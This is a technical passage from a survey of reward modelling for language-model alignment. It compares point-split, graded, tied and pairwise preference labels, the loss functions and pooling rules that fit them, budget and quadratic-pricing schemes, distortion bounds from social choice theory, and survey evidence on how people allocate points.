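The top band has no upper threshold, so its loss is $-\ln\sigma(d - \zeta)$, which is the margin loss. A developer who uses margins for every grade therefore treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better".

The ordered logit uses only the order of the splits. The size of a reward gap still comes from the noise in people's answers, as in Bradley–Terry, and so does the spacing of the thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training answer falls in its correct band, scaling up all the rewards and thresholds together always lowers the loss, so there is no finite solution. They add a penalty on large thresholds to prevent this.

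### When a split can replace repeated choices

Cross-entropy is linear in $q$, so averaging the loss over many splits gives the same result as putting the average split into the formula. If the splits for a pair average $p$, the expected loss is

$$-p\ln\sigma(d) - (1-p)\ln\sigma(-d).$$

Pairwise choices in which people pick $y_1$ with probability $p$ have the same expected loss as point splits that give $y_1$ an average share of $p$. With unlimited data, both formats therefore give the same rewards. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves this for graded answers with any number of levels, if the average answer equals the share of the population that prefers $y_1$.

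The condition allows individual answers to vary. If 80% of people prefer $y_1$, every annotator could write 80 to 20, 60% could write 100 to 0 and the rest 50 to 50, or 80% could write 100 to 0 and the rest 0 to 100. In each case, $y_1$ receives 80 points on average.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's. If some set of rewards can reproduce all the probabilities, training recovers those rewards. Otherwise it finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The compromise of 70, 70 and 85 points for the inconsistent splits 75, 75 and 80 was a fit of this kind. Soft labels don't remove that compromise, since their expected loss is the same as that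 of hard labels.

Soft labels can reduce noise. The square of a number between 0 and 1 is never larger than the number, so splits that average $p$ have a variance of at most $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single choice. When $p = 0.75$, a single choice has a variance of 0.1875. Splits that average 75 points with a standard deviation of 10 have a variance of 0.01, so one such split estimates $p$ about as precisely as 19 choices.

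That figure overstates the saving for a reward model. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) describes a similar result by Menon and colleagues (2021), who found that training a classifier on true class probabilities rather than sampled labels reduces the variance of the training loss. The result follows from the law of total variance, which separates label noise from variation among examples. Soft labels remove only the label noise. A developer who puts the same effort into 19 choices about 19 different prompts also trains the model on more kinds of prompt.

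Liu and colleagues state the benefit in terms of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee that performance on the training data carries over to new data. They prove that, under their unbiasedness condition, complexity is never higher with graded answers than with pairwise choices, and never higher with true probabilities than with graded answers. The theorem doesn't show how many annotations a developer would save. It also doesn't guarantee that seven grades are better than five, since that guarantee would require the five-grade answer to equal the seven-grade answer plus noise that averages to zero. Their training runs used simulated labels constructed to meet the unbiasedness condition, so the runs don't test whether people's answers meet it.

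If people's splits are biased, choices can become more accurate with enough answers. Suppose 75% of people would choose $y_1$, but their splits give it an average of 85 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. After $n$ answers, the expected squared error is $0.01 + 0.01/n$ for the average split and $0.1875/n$ for the share of choices. Choices are more accurate from the 18th answer on, and the error of the average split never falls below 0.01. A reward model that pools thousands of similar pairs would have far more than 18 answers.

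*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes the same trade-off between bias and variance when one model learns from another's soft labels. The best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the truth, which isn't necessarily the one that picks the right answer most often. Likewise, an annotator who always sides with the majority could be a poor source of point splits.

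If the splits express intensity of preference, point splits and pairwise choices will produce different reward gaps however much data is collected. Suppose 95% of annotators choose the safe dose over the overdose, and 95% choose the smoother of two explanations of tides, but their splits average 98 to 2 for the doses and 60 to 40 for the explanations. Fitting to the pairwise choices gives a reward gap of 2.94 for both pairs, while fitting to the splits as soft labels gives 3.89 and 0.41. The soft-label gaps reflect what the annotators reported, but they don't predict choices. A gap of 0.41 implies that only 60% of people would pick the smoother explanation, when 95% did.

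Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. The equivalent instruction for a point split would be to estimate how many people out of 100 would choose each response. This instruction makes the condition more plausible, but the split would no longer measure intensity of preference.

### Splits of 100 to 0

Small errors in lopsided splits have large effects on log-odds. Writing 51 instead of 50 changes the log-odds by 0.04, while writing 99 instead of 98 changes them by 0.70. For a related problem with pairwise choices, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) derives an error bound for the learned reward gap with $p(1-p)$ in the denominator, and recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

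At 100 to 0 the log-odds are infinite, so log-odds regression can't use the answer at all. With cross-entropy, the answer becomes an ordinary Bradley–Terry win, which on its own has no finite best gap. There are several remedies:

- **Clip the split.** Replacing 100 with 99 gives a gap of 4.6, and replacing it with 99.9 gives 6.9. Nothing in the data favours one over the other.
- **Add a small amount to both sides.** With half a point added to each response, 100 to 0 has log-odds of $\ln(100.5/0.5) = 5.3$. With a budget of 10 points, the same rule gives 3.0, so the largest possible gap depends on the size of the budget.
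- **Penalise large gaps.** Adding $0.005d^2$ to the cross-entropy gives a gap of about 3.4 for a 100 to 0 split. The penalty also shrinks every other gap.
- **Use point differences.** The gap can't exceed $k$, so the overdose can never have more than twice the gap of a pair that annotators split 75 to 25.
- **Treat it as a lower bound.** The split then means only that the gap is at least as large as some threshold, which gives the margin loss of the ordered logit's top band.

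The lower bound fits the format best, because an annotator who has given every point to one option can't express a stronger preference. It also lets the rest of the data determine how far the gap exceeds the threshold. Where that data is sparse, the developer still needs a penalty to keep the gap finite.

### Pooling annotators

Suppose two annotators judge the same pair, and one splits the points 90 to 10 while the other splits them 50 to 50. Averaging the points gives 70 to 30, which has log-odds of 0.85. Averaging the log-odds of 2.20 and 0 gives 1.10, which corresponds to a split of 75 to 25. Training on the individual splits with cross-entropy leads to 70 to 30, and log-odds regression leads to 75 to 25, so a developer who chooses between these losses also chooses how to pool the annotators' judgments. For point differences, averaging before or after subtracting gives the same result.

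Averaging log-odds gives lopsided splits more influence than averaging points does. If one annotator writes 99 and another writes 50, the average of the points is 74.5, but the average log-odds corresponds to a split of about 91 to 9. Noise in one person's answers has a similar effect. Someone who writes 82 one day and 98 another averages 90 points, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.20, but the average of the two log-odds is 2.70.

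Averaging the points is right if each split is a noisy estimate of the share of people who prefer $y_1$, because Liu and colleagues' condition is about the average share. Averaging the log-odds makes sense if each split reflects the individual annotator's reward gap and the aim is to estimate the average gap.

Reducing the answers to a majority vote distorts the gaps more. If 70% of people prefer $y_1$, a majority of nine annotators will favour it 90% of the time, and a reward model trained on such majorities would learn a gap of 2.2 instead of 0.85.

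*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses this in a simplified setting where $m$ annotators independently judge each example. If the assumed model of the annotators is correct, using every label recovers the right scale, and the variance in the direction of the learned classifier falls in proportion to $1/m$. Using majority votes inflates the scale by roughly $\sqrt{m}$, and the variance falls only as $1/\sqrt{m}$. If the assumed model is wrong, adding annotators eventually stops helping the method that uses every label, while the majority-vote method keeps improving at the slower rate. The theory covers only yes-or-no labels, but by analogy, reducing splits to wins and losses may be reasonable when only the order of responses matters and the developer doubts the point values.

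None of these averages corrects for people who use the points differently. One annotator might write 98, 75 and 60 for three pairs where another writes 80, 60 and 55. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, offer a method that would treat these two identically. They designed it for indirect signs of strength such as response times, but it could use splits too. It ranks each annotator's comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and adds a dummy comparison with a gap of 0 at the bottom. The probability that comparison $j$ comes next in the ranking is

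$$\frac{e^{d_j}}{\sum_i e^{d_i}},$$

where the sum covers the comparisons not yet ranked, including the dummy. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed ranking likely. With one comparison, the loss reduces to Bradley–Terry. In simulations the method needed 61 to 83% as much data to match Bradley–Terry.

Ranking the splits would remove differences in scale between annotators, including the exaggeration that a single adjustment couldn't fix. Each annotator would still have to use the points consistently from one prompt to the next.

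### Ties as equal splits, coin flips or missing data

With a soft label of 0.5, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the reward gap $d$ is $\sigma(d) - \frac12$. The gradient is zero when the rewards are equal. Otherwise, gradient descent shrinks the gap, whichever response has the higher reward. The gradient's magnitude is 0.38 at a gap of 2 and stays below 0.5 however large the gap. If the gap is zero, training on the RLHF objective leaves the odds between the two responses as they were in the starting model.

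*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* objects that such updates are unnecessary, because if two responses are equally good, either will do, and balancing their likelihoods gains nothing. Its own loss ignores equal splits. But Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out that in DPO the ideal model keeps the starting model's ratio between tied responses, whatever that ratio was, so ties discourage changes that people don't care about.

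When annotators have to pick a winner between equal responses, they may choose at random. Half the labels then produce a gradient of $-\sigma(-d)$ and the other half $\sigma(d)$, which also average to $\sigma(d) - \frac12$. A coin flip has the same expected effect as an equal split but adds label noise with a variance of 0.25, the maximum for a label between 0 and 1. Four coin flips all favour the same response one time in eight, so a reward model trained on a small dataset could learn a preference that nobody has.

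Developers can also drop ties, as some chatbot rankings do. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) uses a weighted Bradley–Terry model, in which dropping ties means giving them a weight of zero. The reward model then never learns from the tied pairs that a difference in something such as length or tone didn't matter to anyone. Keeping only the ties would be worse, because a reward model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same reward.

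Older statistical models treat a tie as a third outcome with its own probability. Chen and colleagues set out the two best known. With strengths $\lambda = e^r$, the Rao–Kupper model of 1967 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \nu\lambda_2}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\lambda_1\lambda_2}{(\lambda_1 + \nu\lambda_2)(\lambda_2 + \nu\lambda_1)}, \qquad \nu \ge 1.$$

Rao and Kupper assumed that judges can't distinguish two items, and so declare a tie, when the observed difference between them is below a threshold of $\ln\nu$. The probability of a win is then $\sigma(d - \ln\nu)$, so the loss for a win is the same as with a margin of $\ln\nu$.

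Davidson's model of 1970 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}, \qquad \nu \ge 0.$$

Davidson wanted the ratio of wins to losses to stay at $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$, as in Bradley–Terry, and the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the win and loss probabilities. In both models, $\nu$ determines how common ties are. Two equally strong responses tie half the time when $\nu$ is 3 in Rao–Kupper or 1 in Davidson, the values Chen and colleagues use.

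The treatment of ties can change the learned gap considerably. For a true gap of 1 and those values of $\nu$, the models predict:

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Gap if ties count as half a win | Gap without the ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| Davidson | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the shrinkage in the first row by assuming that the Rao–Kupper model is true and that people forced to choose between tied responses choose at random. Bradley–Terry then learns the log-odds of the probability of winning plus half the probability of tying, and the gap shrinks by at most $\ln\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$, which is 0.51 for $\nu = 3$. Whether this is a bias, as they call it, depends on what the reward should represent. If it should reproduce the share of people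 who prefer a response, with undecided people counting half for each side, 0.77 is the correct gap.

Under Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$, counting ties as half a win halves every reward gap exactly. Doubling all the learned rewards would undo this, so the distortion is harmless as long as $\nu$ is the same for all pairs. Dropping ties doesn't bias the gaps in this model for any $\nu$, but here it would discard 47% of the answers.

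Recording ties separately gives a developer more information about the reward gap than recording them as equal splits only if the number of ties is informative beyond its effect on the average. Consider one pair with 80 wins and 20 losses, and another with 60 wins, 40 ties and no losses. If ties count as half, both pairs average 0.8 and have an estimated gap of 1.39. The Rao–Kupper model with $\nu = 3$ gives 2.24 for the first pair and 1.61 for the second, because many ties are evidence that the difference is hard to see. Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$ gives 2.77 for both. For any fixed $\nu$, Davidson's estimate depends only on wins minus losses, so equal splits preserve all the information it uses. If $\nu$ is unknown, a developer needs the tie counts to estimate it under either model.

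The tie counts also distinguish indifference from disagreement. The gap would be zero if a hundred people split their points equally, or if fifty strongly preferred one response and fifty the other, but in the second case either response would leave half the users unhappy.

Liu, Pan and colleagues consider the Rao–Kupper model unnecessary for reward modelling because a reward model doesn't have to predict ties, Rao–Kupper has an extra parameter to tune, and extending it to more grades would add more parameters. Afsharrad and colleagues' ordered logit addresses much of the last objection. It is the Rao–Kupper model when there are three grades and symmetric thresholds, and with more grades it learns the extra thresholds during training.

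All of these models assume that a tie means the responses are nearly equal. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that the literature on ties also assumes they are a minority of outcomes. In its own data, by contrast, the most common outcome is that nobody mentions a feature, often because it wasn't noticeable. An annotator who writes 50 to 50 because they can't judge a medical dose would likewise break the assumption of near-equality, and any loss that treats the answer as a tie would reduce the reward gap between the safe response and the dangerous one.

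## Choice theory: what a budget spread over several questions can reveal

Training that improves a language model's answer to one prompt can worsen its answer to another. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation pairs through a DPO run, 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the average loss fell. To handle such trade-offs well, a developer needs to know how much each improvement is worth. Whitfill and Slocum prove that pairwise choices between responses to the same prompt can't always reveal this.

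### The impossibility theorem

In this framework, a language model is a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The developer has preferences over whole models, which determine preferences over responses. One response is better than another if switching to it would improve every model.

The theorem says that no algorithm trained only on such pairwise choices can select the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of feasible models. The proof needs just two models that differ on two prompts. In the running example, model 1 gives the safe dose of paracetamol and the clumsier explanation of tides, while model 2 gives the dangerous dose and the smoother explanation. Two developers might value the improvements like this:

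| | Safe dose instead of dangerous dose | Smoother explanation of tides | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 100 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Developer B | 1 | 3 | Model 2 |

Developer B might be building a tool for science lessons, where hardly anyone will ask about medicine. Both developers choose the safe dose and the smoother explanation, so their datasets are identical. An algorithm therefore returns the same model for both, and that model is wrong for A or for B.

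This is a worst-case result, not an estimate of how often an algorithm would choose wrongly. If a third feasible model gave the better response to both prompts, the choices would be enough to find it. The problem arises when the KL penalty or the limits of the network rule such a model out.

The theorem assumes a single preference, which Whitfill and Slocum attribute to the developer, so disagreement between people plays no part in it. It also assumes the axioms of expected utility theory. The developer can compare any two models, the comparisons are transitive and continuous, and mixing both models with the same third model never reverses a preference. Under these axioms, some reward function $r$ exists such that the developer always prefers the model with the higher value of

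$$\sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

The axioms exclude some reasonable preferences. For example, a developer may want every answer to use the same units but not mind which units. A reward function that scores each answer separately can't represent this preference, because the value of one answer depends on the others.

Two reward functions represent the same preference exactly when

$$r_1(x,y) = a\, r_2(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

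The constant $b(x)$ can differ between prompts, but the scale $a$ must be the same for all of them. Choices within a single prompt do not determine that scale. The sum also has no separate term for how often users send each prompt, so $r$ must include that frequency. An annotator who values one correction at \$5 has not stated how many users would benefit from it.

The companion result concerns willingness to pay. If a dollar is worth the same to people however much they spend, the most they would pay to replace one response with another equals the difference in reward between the two. Whitfill and Slocum fit rewards to these amounts with a squared-error loss and pick the feasible model with the highest total reward. They prove that this always finds the most preferred model if the data cover every prompt and every pair of responses. The proof is short because it assumes that people's answers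 are the true reward differences, all on one scale. It does not show whether people can give such answers.

A different kind of pairwise choice could also distinguish developers A and B. They would disagree if asked whether correcting the dose or smoothing the prose is more important. The theorem doesn't cover that question, because it applies only to comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength is enough to determine a utility function up to a linear transformation.

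Sun and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry theory allows comparisons between responses to different prompts, and argue that these can improve annotation quality. But the developer's preferences over models don't determine whether a good explanation of tides is better than a safe dose, since $b(x)$ is arbitrary. They do determine which improvement matters more, which is a different question.

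### What choice frequencies can add

A user of Bradley–Terry can reply that real choices are noisy. If annotators reverse weak preferences more often than strong ones, win rates contain some of the information that the theorem assumes is missing. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, observe that if one person's choices follow Bradley–Terry, enough repeated choices would recover that person's utilities up to an added constant. In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, ordinary Bradley–Terry models learned something about the sizes of utility differences.

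This reply works across prompts only if the noise is the same on each of them. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, study a model in which it varies:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right).$$

Multiplying the rewards and the noise scale $q(x)$ for one prompt by the same number changes none of its choice probabilities. A gap of 10 with a noise scale of 5 gives a win rate of 88%, and so does a gap of 0.4 with a noise scale of 0.2. The first could be a comparison about an overdose, judged by people without medical training, and the second a comparison of style, judged by careful readers. Choice frequencies therefore give rewards on a separate scale for each prompt, but the developer needs them on a common scale.

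Attention and effort cause similar problems. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that, without further restrictions, many combinations of reward, attention and default habits explain the same comparisons equally well. A habit of picking concise answers can fit Bradley–Terry perfectly even if the annotator would choose differently after more thought. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator's commitment as a temperature that runs from 0, for random labels, to 1, for ordinary Bradley–Terry choices. If annotators try harder on medical prompts, the learned reward gaps there will be larger. Larger gaps may be appropriate for those prompts, but the data don't show whether the increase is the right size.

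The reply also depends on choice frequencies, and most datasets have only one choice per pair. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that one choice per pair is enough to give the highest reward to a response that beats all the others. The result concerns the order of responses to one prompt and doesn't help with trade-offs between prompts.

### A fresh budget for every prompt

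Giving annotators 100 new points for each prompt doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose developer A values the two doses at 950 and 50, and the two explanations of tides at 19 and 1. Under the ratio reading, A splits the points 95 to 5 on both prompts. Developer B values the doses the same way but the explanations at 1,900 and 100, so B also splits the points 95 to 5 on both. The better dose is worth 900 more than the worse one to both developers, but the better explanation is worth 18 more to A and 1,800 more to B. The two-prompt proof therefore still works when point splits replace choices.

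The splits do add information within a prompt. They can show whether a middling response is closer to the best or the worst, which matters if the language model has to choose between always giving the middling response and giving sometimes the best and sometimes the worst.

Under the interval reading, the point splits could also provide a common scale. If a ten-point difference always stands for the same amount of value, 98 to 2 on the doses and 60 to 40 on the explanations would mean that the first improvement is nearly five times as large as the second. But the annotator has to remember that scale, as with ratings, because a budget that starts afresh on each prompt doesn't enforce it.

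### A shared budget depends on its batch

A budget shared across prompts does enforce a common scale, but only within one batch. Suppose an annotator allocates $Q$ credits to the improvements in a batch in proportion to their values. Improvement $i$ then receives

$$c_i = Q\,\frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j},$$

where the sum covers everything in the batch. In this example, the same correction of a wrong date appears in a batch of minor improvements and in a batch of serious errors, and each batch has 100 credits:

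| Improvement | Value | Credits in the minor batch | Credits in the serious batch | Serious batch, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a wrong date | 20 | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| Smoother explanation of tides | 2 | 8 | | |
| Shorter introduction | 2 | 8 | | |
| Tidier list | 1 | 4 | | |
| Correct a dangerous dose | 90 | | 45 | 360 |
| Correct harmful legal advice | 60 | | 30 | 240 |
| Correct a wrong exchange rate | 30 | | 15 | 120 |

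The date correction gets 80 credits in the minor batch and 10 in the other, although its value hasn't changed. If it had appeared only in the minor batch, a reward model trained on the raw credits would learn a larger gap for the date than for the dangerous dose.

Because the date correction appears in both batches, a developer can convert between them. One credit in the serious batch is worth 80/10 = 8 credits in the minor batch, so multiplying the serious batch's credits by 8 gives the last column. With many batches, the developer can estimate each batch's scale along with the rewards, as long as a chain of shared items connects every pair of batches.

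A trivial shared item would get about one credit in the serious batch, so rounding to whole credits could change the conversion factor by half. A very serious one would leave almost no credits for the other items in the minor batch. The method also assumes that the surrounding items don't change how people see the shared one, but a wrong date may seem less important next to a dangerous dose. Using two or more shared items would help detect this, because they should all give the same conversion factor if the assumption holds. If different people judge the two batches, the factor also includes the difference between those people.

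Random assignment can partly replace shared items because large random batches tend to have similar total values, but it works badly if a few rare errors account for most of the value. Whitfill and Slocum tried linking some of their data differently, by setting the value of one reference improvement to 1 and asking for every other value relative to it.

### How the price rule changes the answer

So far, the annotator has reported values in proportion. An annotator who tries to get the most out of the credits may behave differently. Suppose three improvements are worth 4, 2 and 1, and the benefit from each is its value multiplied by the number of votes it receives. With votes $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$, the annotator maximises

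$$4n_1 + 2n_2 + n_3.$$

Under linear pricing, each vote costs one credit. A credit spent on the first improvement always yields 4, while a credit spent on the other two yields 2 or 1, so the best plan puts all 100 votes on the first. That plan yields 400, while a split in proportion to value yields 300. The answer therefore reveals which improvement is most valuable, but not how much the other two are worth.

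Under quadratic pricing, the constraint is $n_1^2 + n_2^2 + n_3^2 = 100$. The annotator does best when every item yields the same benefit for an extra credit. That happens when $v_i / (2n_i)$ equals the same number $\lambda$ for all items, so votes are proportional to values. Substituting into the constraint gives

$$n_i = 10\,\frac{v_i}{\sqrt{4^2 + 2^2 + 1^2}},$$

or about 8.7, 4.4 and 2.2 votes, at a cost of 76, 19 and 5 credits. The votes have the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, but the credits have the ratio 16 to 4 to 1, so a developer has to train on the votes.

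If people can buy only whole votes, they can easily miss the best plan. Allocations of 9, 4 and 1, of 9, 3 and 3, and of 8, 5 and 3 each use at most 100 credits and yield a benefit of 45, so even a perfect maximiser could give the second and third improvements equal votes. Under quadratic pricing, votes also still depend on the batch. In the earlier example, the date correction would get 9.9 votes in the minor batch and 1.8 in the serious one.

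Linear benefits make sense in an election, where one more vote has some chance of changing the outcome. Georgescu and colleagues report that Lalley and Weyl proved quadratic pricing is the only optimal rule if everyone agrees on that chance. If the chance varies between items, the votes for each item are proportional to its value multiplied by its chance. Someone who thinks an extra vote for the first improvement is half as likely to matter, because other people will support it anyway, would cast 6.7, 6.7 and 3.3 votes.

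Other assumptions about benefits lead to different votes under the same prices. If the benefit from item $i$ is $v_i \ln n_i$, so that each further vote adds less, linear pricing gives 57, 29 and 14 votes, in proportion to value. Collewet and Koster's respondent, for whom the benefit of each further point declines in another way, made the *differences* in points equal the differences in value. A developer who sees only the votes can't tell which benefit function the respondent had.

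The derivation also assumes that annotators care about the result, value each improvement independently and understand the prices. A paid annotator may never use the language model, and to someone with no stake in it, every allocation is equally good, so the quickest is the most attractive. Bonuses create a stake, but often in something other than the result. Whitfill and Slocum paid by the hour with bonuses for congruence, which gives annotators a reason to predict their colleagues' answers. An annotator without a stake may still follow an instruction to divide credits in proportion to importance. In that case, linear credits measure value directly, and quadratic prices only complicate the task.

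### What a fixed total removes

When $K$ scores must add up to $Q$, their average is always $Q/K$, so information about the overall level of quality is lost. This loss doesn't affect the trade-offs in the theorem, because they stay the same when the developer adds any constant $b(x)$ to the rewards for a prompt. It matters when the developer uses rewards as absolute scores, for instance to discard every response below a threshold. Including "no answer" among the options would restore a reference point. The loss is more serious with a budget across prompts, because the scores no longer show how much is at stake in the whole batch, which the developer needs to know to compare batches.

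A fixed total also makes the scores depend on each other. If the scores have equal variance $s^2$ and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance of their sum is

$$K s^2 + K(K-1)\,\bar\rho\, s^2.$$

The credits each person gives to $K$ items add up to the same total, so the variance of their sum is zero. If the items have equal variances, the average correlation between them must be $\bar\rho = -1/(K-1)$. This is −1 for two items, −0.5 for three and −0.11 for ten, whatever people think. If people who give more credits to accuracy give fewer to tone, the fixed total may be the only reason. Individual pairs can still have positive correlations if others are negative enough. Someone who gives one of ten items nine credits too many has to take nine from the others, so a loss that treats the ten errors as independent is wrong.

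*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) shows that if each person's utilities must sum to one, adding a duplicate option changes the set of utilities consistent with people's rankings. Suppose an annotator divides 100 points between A and B as 75 to 25, and someone then adds a paraphrase of A. Under the ratio reading, the split becomes 43 for A, 43 for the paraphrase and 14 for B. The ratio of A to B is still three to one, but the difference has fallen from 50 points to 29. Duplicates are common because language models often produce several versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues report that ordinary Bradley–Terry training is also sensitive to them.

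### Equal budgets as a way to compare people

A developer who gives several people 100 credits each treats their total stakes as equal. Suppose a parent values the safe dose at 90 and the smoother explanation at 10, while a student values them at 1 and 9. Together, they value the safe dose at 91 and the explanation at 19. If both divide their credits in proportion to these values, the parent gives 90 and 10, the student gives 10 and 90, and the two improvements tie at 100 credits each.

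One argument for equal budgets is that there is no agreed way to compare different people's utilities. The axioms above fix a person's reward function only up to a scale, so an experimenter couldn't observe the numbers 90 and 9 in the example. Equal budgets stop people from gaining influence by exaggerating. They also remove the advantage that wealth gives when votes cost money, which Georgescu and colleagues consider a strength of fixed credits.

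But people's stakes differ. Credits give someone unaffected by any of the decisions as much influence as someone whose health depends on one of them. In the money version of quadratic voting, the unaffected person could keep their money. Credits have no other use, so people have every reason to spend them all, and the votes then show each person's priorities relative to their own total. Georgescu and colleagues argue that results for the money version carry over to fixed budgets in large populations, but that seems doubtful when everyone spends the full budget.

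Whether equal budgets buy equal numbers of votes also depends on the pricing. With 100 credits each, everyone gets 100 votes under linear pricing. Under quadratic pricing, someone who cares about one item gets 10 votes, while someone who cares equally about ten items gets about 3.2 on each, or 32 in total. People can get more votes per credit by cooperating. If two people each want 10 votes on a different item, each can cast 5 votes on both items, which produces the same totals for half the credits.

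Whitfill and Slocum use a similar rule, dividing each person's answers by the standard deviation of those answers. They justify it by the free scale $a$ in the reward function, but being free to rescale one preference as a whole doesn't imply that different people's scales should match. The correction makes sense if labellers are all estimating the developer's preference, differ only in how they use numbers, and see comparable prompts. If one labeller happens to get all the dangerous errors and another gets only differences in style, the correction shrinks the first labeller's answers to the same scale as the second's.

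### How much welfare pairwise choices can lose

Social choice theorists use *distortion* to measure how much utility can be lost when a method lacks information about how strongly people hold their preferences. Distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest average utility that any response or mix of responses could achieve to the average utility of what the method chooses. A distortion of 2 means the method could lose half the achievable utility. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the user prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u_1 - u_2))$, where a larger $\eta$ means less noise.

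They prove that with one choice per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

even with unlimited users. This is about 1.1 for $\eta = 1$, 2.5 for $\eta = 5$ and 5 for $\eta = 10$. The bound grows as noise falls because nearly deterministic choices reveal less about intensity.

The proof uses a minority with a strong preference. For $\eta = 5$, suppose 20% of users have utility 1 for response A and 0 for every other response, while 80% have utility 0 for A and 0.1 for each of the others. A then has the highest average utility, at 0.20 compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But every response wins about half its comparisons with every other, so no method can find A from the win rates except by luck.

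Point splits may help here, depending on the reading. Under the interval reading with a common scale, the minority would split A against another response 100 to 0 and the majority 45 to 55, so A would average 56 points and win. Under the ratio reading, the majority would split them 0 to 100, because 0.1 is infinitely many times 0, and their faint preference would appear as strong as the minority's. A would then average 20 points, worse than under pairwise choice.

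RLHF does worse than the best possible method. Without a KL penalty, it selects the response with the highest average win rate, which is the Borda rule from voting theory. Gölz and colleagues showed that RLHF's distortion grows at least in proportion to $\eta$ and at most in proportion to $\eta^2$. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) lowered the upper limit to twice the bound above, from 25 to 10 when $\eta = 10$. They proved the same limit for the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins and corresponds to training on majority labels.

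With a limit on KL divergence, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in $\eta$. In the example by Gölz and colleagues, most comparisons involve a popular response that the starting model almost never produces. Fitting those comparisons makes the reward model wrongly rank the two responses that the language model can realistically choose between. Nash learning from human feedback, which aims for a model whose responses win at least half the time against any other feasible model, achieves the best possible bound on distortion with or without the limit.

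Information about users can reduce the loss without any measure of intensity. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a model that can answer different groups differently. Their method achieves the same bound for every group at once, even if groups overlap. The bound can't be improved when group membership is unrelated to preferences, but distortion approaches 1 in a group whose members share a favourite response. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated choice per person. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The test treats the ratings as true utilities, which assumes that everyone uses the rating scale the same way.

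Asking each person more questions is another option. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that one choice per annotator can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild structural conditions, two choices per annotator are enough to identify how preferences are distributed, and a developer can then optimise for whichever measure of welfare they choose.

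## Survey experiments: point allocation against ratings and choices

Any loss function for point splits assumes that people use the points in a particular way. Hauser and Shugan (1980) tested several such assumptions by giving 41 managers 16 split questions each and checking the answers against ordinal, interval and ratio readings. The answers of about 34 managers (83%) were at least ordinal, meaning that they fit some ranking of the options, while those of the other 7 fit no ranking. Hauser and Shugan classed about 18 managers (44%) as interval respondents and about 7 (17%) as ratio respondents.

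A developer who applies one equation to everyone's splits will therefore probably misread some annotators. A sample of 41 managers is too small to estimate precisely how many, since the 95% confidence interval around the 44% runs from roughly 29% to 59%.

Hauser and Shugan also used the splits to predict which option each manager would put first. Estimates that used only the winner of each split were correct for 57% of managers, compared with 72% for interval estimates and 74% for ratio estimates.

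Most of the gain came from options that ordinal estimation left tied. Suppose a manager splits 100 points 90 to 10 between A and C, and 60 to 40 between B and C, but never compares A with B. Looking only at which option won each comparison, A and B tie for first because both beat C, while the points put A ahead. Asking the manager to choose between A and B would also have broken the tie. The result therefore supports the claim that intensity questions can shorten a survey, but not the stronger claim that points contain information that choices could never reveal.

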